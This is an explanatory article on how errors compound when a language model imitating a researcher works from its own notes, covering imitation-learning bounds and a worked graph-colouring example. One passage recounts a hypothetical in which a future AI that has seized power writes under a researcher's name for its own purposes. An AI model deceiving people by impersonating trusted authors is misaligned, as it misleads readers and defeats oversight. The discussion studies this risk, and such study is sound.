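# Compounding error when an emulated researcher works from its own notes

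## What is an emulated researcher, and why does it matter that it reads its own notes?

An emulated researcher is a language model that continues one person's research in the way that person would. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Given a mathematician's collected papers and a problem she has not yet tackled, it will predict what she would write about the problem. If the prediction is good enough, it is a piece of research. The person, who may be alive or dead, is called the original, and the model that a developer has trained or prompted for the job is called the emulation.

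An emulation can make errors, such as recording a false lemma (a smaller result on the way to a theorem). It can also lack fidelity, which here means closeness to what the original researcher would have done, whether or not it is correct. A model that repeats a mistake the researcher often makes is faithful to her, but it is unfaithful if it finds a valid proof by a method she always refused to use.

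Many AI systems that do research don't imitate anyone and only need to be correct. The agents in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) developed methods for repairing ten known failures in AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from human ideas did not help. But benchmarks scored all of these methods. An emulation is attractive mainly for work that no benchmark can score, where the reason to believe a result is that a researcher with a good record reached it. The less the emulation resembles that researcher, the weaker this reason becomes.

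### Why people want to emulate researchers

The proposals come mostly from AI alignment, a field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and is short of good researchers. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines uploading the minds of the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, and running thousands of the uploads. Nobody can do this yet, so the practical version is a prompt meant to make a language model reason as they do. A later post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, named after the institute's co-founder, proposes teams of hundreds of virtual researchers, each made by giving a strong model a person's writings. Imitation also has some reputation for safety. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that a very capable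 imitator of humans would pose a risk of human extinction.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued for the idea and against it in the same post, under the name human mimicry. In its favour, he expects emulated researchers to do no worse than the researchers themselves, and perhaps better, since they can run faster than real time. Imitating people is also a simple thing to train for, and the result is about as well-intentioned as the people it imitates. (He assumes for the sake of argument that training really does produce a system that aims at imitation.)

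His objection starts from the difference between simulating a researcher and predicting one. A simulation runs a copy of the person, such as an uploaded mind, for a long time in a stable place suited to research. A language model asked for a Wentworth post dated 2050 instead predicts what text under that heading would probably look like, given everything that may happen in our world by then. If the model predicts that an AI system will have seized power by 2050, the accurate answer is whatever that system would write under Wentworth's name for its own purposes.

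So the model has to go beyond the existing writing, but not too far. The post from 2050 is useless if it only repeats what Wentworth has already published, and it may be dangerous to read if the model extrapolates too well. Wentworth thinks nobody knows how much room there is between the two, or whether it is enough to be useful. He measures the limit in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the odds. If the model puts humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at one in 32, mimicry has to supply five bits, and the more bits it has to supply, the less he trusts it.

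A commenter suggested asking instead for the work of someone who had spent thirty years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth replied that all the model's training text comes from our world, and that fiction set in other worlds only shows how people in ours imagine them. He still considers mimicry the best of what he calls the dumb alignment ideas. He advises anyone forced to use it to ask for work dated in the near future and to read the output before going further.

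Many people do not share the forecast behind the part about a hostile AI, but the emulation must go beyond the existing writing regardless of that forecast, as must an emulation of a nineteenth-century geometer. Someone following Wentworth's advice about near dates might ask for next month's work, feed it back in and ask for the month after. This replaces one long leap with many short ones, each based on text that the model wrote. The same holds for a scheme in the comments, in which the researcher wakes repeatedly on the same day with a written record of all previous work but no memory of doing it. The emulation's notes are everything it wrote earlier and reads again, including drafts, logs, summaries and stated conclusions.

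Human researchers also reread their notes, but they change between readings. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a language model can imitate "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of introductory category theory, but not the process by which Joe grows over years in a field that the training data does not cover. Joe's brain changes as he learns, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. One critic replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them when it reads them back. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model that has never been trained on linear algebra finds its own notes on the subject as opaque as the textbooks. Nobody had run that experiment when he wrote. Either way, an emulation with fixed weights keeps what it has found out since training only in its notes.

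### What an emulation learns from

The available record of a researcher is mostly finished work. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system that builds agents modelled on individual scientists, can use transcripts and personal notes when they are available. But it tracks how a scientist's interests shifted by dividing their publication history into periods and summarising each one.

Papers leave out most of the work that led to them. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, complained that mathematical datasets pair theorems with final proofs and contain almost nothing about the stages between, such as intermediate conjectures, searches for counterexamples and analogies with other theorems. According to *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), decisions about which question to pursue next also tend to stay in notebooks, conversations and memory. Liu, Pei and colleagues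 (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call the loss a "Storytelling Tax", because authors drop failed experiments and rejected hypotheses to get a linear narrative. As a rough indication of its size, they report that failed runs took 90.2% of the money spent on 24,008 runs by AI agents on research-engineering tasks. Nobody has a comparable figure for human mathematicians.

Developers can use a model to generate the missing process. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) used a model to work backwards from 1.8 million finished papers to a course of writing that might have produced each one. These reconstructions may well teach another model to write papers, but they are poor evidence of how a given author produced a paper, since the author did not supply them. A record of the actual process would have to come from the researcher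 being emulated. A commenter on *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* guessed that a thousand pages of unedited thought might significantly improve an emulation of Yudkowsky.

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a person a model can reproduce from their papers alone, using the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers. The team gave models a researcher's earlier papers, asked them to approach a problem from that researcher's newest topic, and compared the answer with what the researcher had written in the introduction to the real paper. Three doctoral students graded a hundred answers for each method. Of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, they judged 2% successful, 51% simple imitation of the earlier work, 38% failed attempts at the researcher's way of thinking, and 9% unrelated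 to it.

In the same study's automatic scores, models did better with the right researcher's papers than with a random colleague's, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the models respond to who the author is. But GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 out of 5 for similarity to the real text with no papers, against 3.62 with the right papers, and the other three models in the main comparison also scored slightly higher without them. So on that measure, the right papers did better than a random colleague's because the colleague's papers lowered the score. Models have become much stronger since GPT-5.1 and may extract more from the papers, though the papers contain the same information.

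An emulation that works from its own log has to treat that log as the original researcher treated her notes, which she wrote constantly but almost never published. Her papers show how she uses a lemma once she has proved it, but not whether she recomputes a hunch she wrote down a few days earlier, asks a colleague about it or crosses it out.

### The vocabulary of imitation learning

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system on an expert's recorded behaviour. Many of its examples involve robots and cars, but its terms also apply reasonably well to research.

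A step is one decision that adds to the notes, such as choosing the next case to test or recording a result. A state is the situation in which the emulation takes a step; for a language model, that includes all the text in its context window. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in each state. The original has a policy, even if nobody could write it down, and the emulation has another. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, here a whole run of research. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in a trajectory.

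Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict the expert's recorded actions from the states the expert was in. The expert gives no further input. Training a language model on a researcher's papers is behaviour cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word.

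Its weakness lies in where the states come from. In the notation of *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step t when policy π makes the decisions, and take the average over the run:

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

Behaviour cloning makes the error small on average over $d_{\pi_e}$, the distribution of states that the expert's policy reaches. In use, the learner's policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses the actions, so the states come from a different distribution, $d_{\pi_\theta}$. This difference is called covariate shift. A low error on the expert's states guarantees little about the error on the learner's, which may include states the expert never reached. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which the learner deviates a little, reaches a less familiar state, predicts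 the expert's action less accurately there, and deviates more.

Exposure bias is the same mismatch in a language model. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) defines it as the difference between training, when the model continues text that people wrote, and use, when it continues its own. A mistaken word becomes part of the context for the next word and can cause further mistakes. Researchers still disagreed about how much this matters in practice when *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) appeared.

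The shift has been measured in models that work over many turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two coding models with the stronger model they had learned from by behaviour cloning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten software problems. At each turn, they represented the whole history of the run, including the model's own earlier output, as a point in a numerical space. The distance between the imitators and the expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The expert was another model and the work was fixing bugs, so the curve applies to an emulated mathematician only by analogy. It also measures distance from the expert, which doesn't show whether the imitators' code was any worse.

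### Three sessions with one log

A hypothetical mathematician studies how many colours are needed to mark the points of a network so that no two linked points match. An emulation of her continues work she had begun on one family of networks. It works in sessions and remembers nothing between them, so each session begins by reading the previous session's log.

In the first session, the emulation tries small networks. Towards the end it writes, "Four colours seem to be enough for the whole family. Checked up to nine points." The note is reasonable but doubtful, because a network with forty points might need five colours.

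The emulation begins its second session by reading that log. It wants to prove a theorem about splitting these networks into simpler pieces, and the argument needs a limit on the number of colours, so it takes one from the log. The proof begins "Since four colours are enough", omitting both the word "seem" and the mention of nine points. The closing summary records the splitting theorem as proved.

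In the third session, the emulation reads the summary and plans its next steps. It decides to extend the theorem to a larger family and to stop searching for networks that need five colours, because it believes none exist. That search was the most likely way to discover the mistake, if there is one.

No session did anything strange, given the log it had read. But if the mathematician had done the first day's work herself, she would have remembered the next morning that she stopped at nine points because it was late, and she might have spent the week looking for a network that needs five colours. If four colours turn out to be enough, the emulation's plan is sound, but it is still very different from hers. If four are not enough, and she tended to trust small cases too much, the emulation has made the same mistake she would have made.

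Suppose the emulation departs from her on one step in a hundred. If no departure affected later steps, a run of 300 steps would contain about three, and a run twice as long about six. But the entry about four colours changed what the second session proved and what the third session planned. Does the total departure grow faster than the number of steps, and if so, how much faster?

If the original researcher is alive and willing, she can try to correct the emulation by reading its log and saying what she would have done. This is the idea behind DAgger, a standard method for correcting imitators. But by the third session, the summary she reads lists the theorem as proved, and the words "checked up to nine points" are two sessions back, so she may miss the error.

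## How fast can small errors grow in imitation learning?

In the worst case, the total loss from an imitator's errors grows with the square of the length of the run, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this for behaviour cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

### The quadratic bound

Let e be the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations the expert reached. Assume that the expert has only one action for each situation, so any other action counts as different, and that e is the same in new situations of this kind as in the training examples.

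When the learner acts alone, it does exactly what the expert would have done until its first mistake. Up to then it is still in a situation the expert would have reached, so e still applies. If the error rate is the same at every step, the chance that the learner has made a mistake by step t is at most e·t, the sum of the chances for the separate steps. This sum is never too low, even if mistakes tend to come together, so the argument does not need independent errors.

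After the first mistake, covariate shift means that e may no longer apply. The proof therefore assumes the worst, which is that every later step costs one unit, the maximum. The unit can stand for anything that matters in the task. For an emulation, it could be a step that relies on a false lemma, or a step that the original would not have taken. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most e·t, and over the whole run it is at most

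$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,t \;=\; e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{eT^2}{2}.$$

The published bound is twice as large. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2,$$

where J is the expected total cost of a run, π* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the learner's. The extra factor of two covers learners whose mistakes come early. If e is only an average over the run, all the mistakes could fall on the first step, which would then go wrong with probability eT and spoil all T steps. A researcher who chooses a bad definition on the first day is in this position.

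The bound also compares the learner with the expert, who can make mistakes. If the cost counts false lemmas, the emulation may record as many as the original researcher would have, plus the additional ones the bound allows.

Suppose e is 0.001, the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, and the learner never returns once it has left the expert's path. The chance of having left by step t is then exactly 1 − (1 − e)^t. Adding this up gives about 4.9 steps off the path in a run of 100, and about 368 in a run of 1,000. The longer run is ten times as long and costs 75 times as much. (The approximation eT²/2 gives 5 and 500. It is too high for the longer run because a run of 1,000 steps cannot go on getting worse once the learner has probably left the path.)

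If the learner instead has a 10% chance of returning at each step, it stays off course for 10 steps on average, and the total time off course in a long run falls to about 10 steps.

| Error rate per step | Chance of return per step | Steps off the path in 100 | Steps off the path in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | none | 4.9 | 368 |
| 0.0005 | none | 2.5 | 213 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.9 | 9.8 |

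Halving the error rate helps much less than this modest chance of return. Without any return, the error rate would have to be about fifty times lower to bring 368 down to 10. The chance of return also makes the growth close to linear, so a run ten times as long accumulates about eleven times as much error.

The quadratic bound is tight, in the sense that some problems really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its previous output as input. They give the expected number of mistakes as

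$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is the count if a mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. When e is 0.001, that is about 284 wrong answers in 1,000 steps.

### The argument that success decays exponentially

A simpler and better-known argument concerns the chance of a perfect run. If each step is independently right with probability p, the chance that all t steps are right is p^t, which shrinks exponentially as t grows. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that the chance of staying within the set of correct answers falls exponentially with each token. He also calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

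*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula round to find the run length H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A run has an even chance of being perfect at about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 steps if p is 0.999. So making a tenth as many mistakes allows runs about ten times as long.

The formula relies on errors being independent, because average accuracy alone does not determine how many runs are perfect. Suppose one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 have no mistakes. Accuracy is still 99%, but 99% of runs are perfect at any length. Dependence can also lower the share of perfect runs. If every run of 100 steps contains exactly one mistake, accuracy is again 99%, but no run is perfect, although the formula predicts 37%.

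It also counts a run as failed if there is a mistake anywhere in it. A mathematician who writes a wrong sign and fixes it two lines later has failed by this standard. A reader commenting on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post that disputes the argument, replied that models which reason in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but questions three assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. He proposes testing the argument against a model with two states, on and off the path, and some chance of returning to the path. His example is a language model that works with a proof checker, which rejects an invalid step so that the model can try another.

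The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved a million-step disk-moving puzzle without an error, with the strategy written into every agent's prompt. Under p^t, a run of that length has an even chance of success only if fewer than one step in 1.4 million goes wrong. The result is consistent with the formula and shows that a whole system's error rate can be extremely low when the right method is known in advance, but an emulated mathematician has no such method to copy into each prompt.

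*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^t as a baseline and adds a contaminated state between success and failure. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.03 for q and 0.05 for b, the average run lasts about 53 steps before it fails if r is zero, 120 if r is 0.1 and 387 if r is 0.5. As in the simpler calculation, the outcome of a long run depends mainly on recovery.

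*ReflectPO* (2026) reports how often Qwen3-8B, a small language model, recovered from errors on tasks that involve many calls to software tools. Another model judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them. The agent recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. The 18.74% includes corrections made at any later point in a run, so it is much worse than a 10% chance of recovery at each step, which would eventually correct nearly every error in a long run. If an emulation with an error rate of 0.001 per step corrected 18.74% of its errors immediately and the rest never, it would still spend about 316 of 1,000 steps off the path, compared with 368 if it never recovered. Larger models may well do better.

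A model that makes fewer errors does not necessarily correct a larger share of them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed 16.7% of its errors. After these corrections, about 5% of the stronger model's answers were still wrong, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. The stronger model's few errors were probably the ones that were hard to see, and in a long run those are also the errors that stay in the notes.

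### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues measure the damage from one wrong step by imagining that the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let Q with subscript k be the expected cost of the next k steps if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert does everything after that. A problem has recoverability constant u if

$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*) \le u$$

for every action a, every step t and every state s that the learner can reach at that step. The second term is the cost if the expert takes the current step as well. A small u therefore means that the expert can repair any single mistake cheaply. The bound then becomes

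$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe',$$

where e′ is the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches.

The proof replaces the original with the emulation one step at a time. It starts with a run that the original does entirely by herself. Next, the emulation does the first step and the original does the rest, then the emulation does the first two steps, and so on until it does them all. Each replacement adds at most u to the error if the two disagree at that step, and nothing if they agree. There are T replacements, so the total added error is at most u times T times e′.

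If the expert recovers from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the cost grows linearly. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

A small u is not enough for an emulation, though. Behaviour cloning lowers e but not necessarily e′. DAgger's linear bound comes from training on the learner's own states. Also, u measures how well the expert recovers from an error, not how well the emulation does. In the earlier example about colouring networks, the mathematician might look at the summary, ask why four colours are enough and find a counterexample in an hour. That would make u small, but it would not help an emulation that reads the same summary and carries on.

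The size of u also depends on what counts as a cost. Suppose a step costs one unit if it differs from what the original researcher would do in the same situation. Then, as Ross and colleagues note, u is at most one, because after she takes over she always agrees with herself. By that standard, the emulation's third session did little wrong, because she too might have stopped looking for networks that need five colours if given a summary that listed the theorem as proved. But she would not have had that summary. If a step instead costs one unit whenever the log differs materially from the one she would have produced, a single early departure can add a unit at every remaining step. People who trust an emulation because of her record also need its log to be like hers, which is much harder to achieve.

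### Three regimes

Behaviour cloning often works well in practice, despite the quadratic bound. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this in terms of whether the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and whether the expert's record covers the situations the learner gets into.

In what Spencer and colleagues call the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data e goes to zero and there is no error to compound. They found that the standard imitation learning benchmarks fall in this regime and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about harder problems.

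In the other two regimes, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of it reproduces the expert's policy exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that perceives its surroundings differently from the human it copies. An emulation has a similar handicap if the original acted on things that were never written down, such as the late hour that made the mathematician stop at nine points, and more training on her papers won't supply them.

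Whether misspecification leads to quadratic growth depends on coverage. In the hard regime, the learner reaches situations that the expert never visited, so the record contains no example of how the expert would get out of them. An error of order eT² is then unavoidable in the worst case, unless the expert answers further questions. In the middle regime, which Spencer and colleagues call "Goldilocks", the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. More exactly, the learner is in any given state at most C times as often as the expert was:

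$$\frac{\rho_{\hat\pi}(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)} \le C \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where ρ is the share of time that each policy spends in the state. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of TCue and eT². Suppose T is 1,000, e is 0.001, u is 5 and C is 20. The quadratic bound allows a cost of 1,000, which is no limit at all on a run of that length, while the other allows 100. If C were 200, the second bound would also reach 1,000 and would be equally useless.

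Their main example is a car learning to drive from recordings of a human driver. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the car learns to predict its next action from its previous one. On the road, if the car brakes once by mistake, this rule makes it keep braking, and it stays where it is. The error rate on the recordings is still low because they contain very few of the situations in which the rule fails.

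An emulation could learn a similar rule from a researcher's papers, where a lemma on page three is nearly always still true on page ten because she removed the false ones before publication. A comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* predicts that grammar will hold up in texts of any length, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, and a model can learn from them how to carry on. It also predicts that scientific papers will be much harder, since they contain few examples of a mistake and its repair. If an emulation has learned only from finished papers, C is likely to be very large in the states that matter, where the notes contain a mistake.

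### Exponential growth in continuous control

For some physical systems, the growth is worse than quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for learners whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint. Their error in use can exceed their error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away quickly on their own. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a policy about as simple as the expert's.

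The proof sets up two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the data. Each system has an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert well. If the learner imitates closely, it destabilises one of the systems, and small errors there grow by some factor at every step. An error that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. In a simulation of such a system, taking random actions or doing nothing did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because the resulting errors did not build up.

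*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. It shows that robots can avoid exponential error growth in some settings by committing to several actions at a time.

The theorem does not carry over to text, because a learner that chooses between discrete options can match the expert's choice exactly, whereas one that sets a force is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues count the lines of a mathematical proof as discrete, and in discrete cases error grows at most polynomially. A newer analysis finds that error need not depend on the length of the run when the learner trains on the loss used for language models. The quadratic bound is therefore the appropriate worst case for an emulation, and the exponential bound mainly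 concerns robotics.

### Which case do research notes resemble?

An emulation can correct some false lemmas quickly. If it writes that four colours are enough and the next program it runs finds a ten-point network that needs five, it can cross out the claim and lose a few steps. Experiments, calculations and proof checkers all provide chances to catch such errors. But a false lemma can also become the basis for later work and end the search that would have exposed it, as the four-colour claim did. The calculations above assume that an emulation's chance of recovery is fixed, but a mistake can lower it.

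A run will probably contain both kinds of error. Suppose the error rate is again 0.001, and nine errors in ten have a 10% chance of correction at each step, while the tenth is permanent. A run of 1,000 steps then has about 56 steps off the path, 48 of them because of permanent errors. Better correction of ordinary slips could remove at most about 8 of the 56.

*World Model Science* (2026) found a similar mixture in language-model agents on benchmark tasks. It reconstructed what each agent must have believed about its task and compared this with the true state. The errors came in cascades whose sizes followed a power law, so most were small and a few were very large. Longer runs allowed larger cascades. Agents could keep taking individually valid steps after their overall picture had become wrong, much as the emulation, in its second session, argued soundly from an unsupported claim. When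 agents acted in a physical or simulated environment, their false beliefs were shallow and they could recover from them, perhaps because they kept getting evidence from their surroundings. Research with an experiment every few steps should resemble those tasks more than research that builds on a definition for weeks.

Departures from what the original researcher would have done are harder to recover from than mathematical errors, because a true theorem leads to no contradiction, even if she would never have pursued it. If four colours really are enough for the whole family, no calculation will give the emulation a reason to return to the search she would have made. Even if the claim is false and the emulation finds out, correcting the lemma does not put it where she would have been, because it has spent those steps on a different theorem and its notes are full of the results.

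## Do these results hold for a language model that imitates a researcher?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, so it leaves open how large that rate is after training and whether it depends on the length of the run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) answers both questions for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. It shows that long runs need not go any worse than short ones if the model can represent the expert exactly and learns from complete recordings of the expert's runs. This is the strongest case against inevitable compounding, but an emulation of a person breaks several of its assumptions, most importantly that the model can represent the expert exactly.

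### Comparing whole runs

The logarithmic loss for each recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to that action. The losses for a run add up to log(1/P), where P is the product of these probabilities. P is the model's probability of taking the whole recorded sequence of actions. So although training goes through the text one word at a time, it selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable as wholes.

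Foster and colleagues therefore compare the expert and the learner by the runs they produce, using a measure called the squared Hellinger distance. For every possible run τ, it takes the square root of the run's probability under the expert, P, and under the learner, Q, and adds up the squared differences:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

The squared distance is 0 if the two produce every run equally often and 2 if they never produce the same run. Some papers halve it. If the expert always produces one particular run and the learner reproduces it 95% of the time, the squared distance is about 0.05, roughly the chance that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in the run.

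For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the result is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here J is the expected score of a run, π* is the expert's policy and π̂ the learner's. R is the highest possible score for a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies in training, and n is the number of complete recorded runs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, a thousand recorded runs and δ = 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 0.15. The horizon, written H in this literature, does not appear in the formula.

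A simplified version of the argument shows why the length of the runs doesn't matter. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 5% of runs. The chance that 200 recorded runs show no departure is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about one in 29,000. Even with a thousand such candidates, there is less than a 4% chance that any of them fits all the recordings. These figures are the same for runs of ten steps or ten thousand, because a longer recording has more steps at which a departure can show up.

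As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the learner stays in the expert's states until the two first disagree. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's, and covariate shift cannot raise it. After the first disagreement we again assume the worst case, which here is losing the entire score, R.

None of this contradicts the quadratic bound. If a learner's mistakes are spread thinly over many steps, longer recordings expose more of them, and the error rate per step is lower. If the mistakes are bunched in a few runs, the rate may stay the same, but most runs contain no mistake. The quadratic bound also covers the case where the error rate is high and the mistakes are spread thinly, which training on complete runs rules out.

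The effect of a run's length depends on how the run is scored. If a run earns one score at the end, such as 1 for a correct theorem and 0 otherwise, R stays at 1 and length has no effect. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the possible loss grows linearly with H. Foster and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable in general, even with only two candidate policies and a learner that can question the expert during training. The learner should also use one set of weights at every step, as language models do, because log|Π| would grow with H if it learned a separate policy for each step.

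### Experts who act partly at random

A mathematician may be equally happy to try one example or another. She would not repeat her own steps if she started the same project again, so an emulation can only aim to make each choice as often as she would. Small differences in these frequencies are harder to detect. If she picks each of two examples half the time and the emulation picks them 60% and 40% of the time, each probability is off by 0.1, but the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.01. In general, the loss can be as large as the Hellinger distance itself.

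The error bound for a random expert therefore shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The bound still doesn't depend on the run's length if the whole run earns a single bounded score. But if each step can earn a point, a learner needs on the order of H² recorded runs to learn anything useful in the worst case. It needs only on the order of H runs if no single action changes the expected outcome much in either direction. That condition is plausible when a researcher is choosing between two test cases, but less so when choosing what to prove.

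### The experiments on games, control and text

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training one neural network, the expert, to do a task, then training a second network from scratch to imitate its recorded runs. The two networks had the same design, so the imitator was capable of representing the expert. The researchers kept the expert's average score at or below 1 for every run length, so that the imitator could not lose more points on longer runs simply because more were available.

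As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's loss stayed about the same in Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk. It fell slightly in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, possibly because longer runs contain more examples. In a small driving game with obstacles, the loss rose a little with the horizon.

Results were less favourable in the text experiment, where a small language model had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. For a given number of recordings, the imitator did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, which makes log|Π| larger. In support, they show that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with string length.

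That explanation fits the theory, but it makes the results less reassuring for an emulation. A walking figure needs about the same policy at step 400 as at step 40. Closing brackets depends on what came much earlier in the string, as research depends on earlier lemmas and definitions, so the bracket task is probably the closest of the four to an emulation's work.

### When no setting of the model matches the original

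When the model is misspecified, error can again grow with the horizon H. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed problems in which the best setting of the model is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, but next-token training settles on one whose squared distance is of order min(1, ε²H). More data does not reduce that distance. The table shows the results for ε² = 0.001. Its figures are orders of magnitude because the theorem leaves out constant factors. The last column is the square root of the one before it and is an upper limit on how much quality a run can lose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

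| Steps in the run | Squared distance of the best setting | Squared distance after training | Possible loss of quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

At 1,000 steps, the guarantee is worthless, although a setting exists that would lose at most about 0.03.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how this happens. When runs are 100 steps long, the expert flips a fair coin at every step in 99 runs out of 100. In the remaining run, which starts from a different and recognisable context, the expert writes "heads" 100 times. The model has one adjustable number between 0 and 1, which it must use in both contexts. At 0, it flips a fair coin in both contexts. At 1, its chance of heads is 52.5% in the common context and 73% in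 the rare one.

Training ends at the setting of 1, although 0 is clearly better. The setting of 0 is exactly right in 99 runs out of 100, while 1 gets those runs slightly wrong and still has almost no chance of producing 100 heads in a row. Training favors 1 because the logarithmic loss adds up over all 100 steps of the rare run. Moving from 0 to 1 lowers the average loss by 0.38 through the rare run and raises it by only 0.12 through the common ones, but it increases the squared distance from 0.02 to about 0.08. If the runs have 10,000 steps and the rare context comes up once in 10,000 runs, the best setting has a squared distance of 0.0002, and training still ends at about 0.06.

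The coin flips in this example do not depend on earlier flips, so the model's own output cannot cause errors through covariate shift. A misspecified emulation could therefore drift from the original over a long run even if it never reread its notes, and any error from rereading them would be extra. A bias of 2.5 percentage points is nearly undetectable at any one step and becomes noticeable only in the total. Large language models have billions of parameters and can usually keep two contexts apart, so the effect should be much weaker in most of their work. But it could appear where a model lacks capacity or information, for instance if a few long and unusual logs affect how it writes ordinary ones.

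### Can a better training method avoid it?

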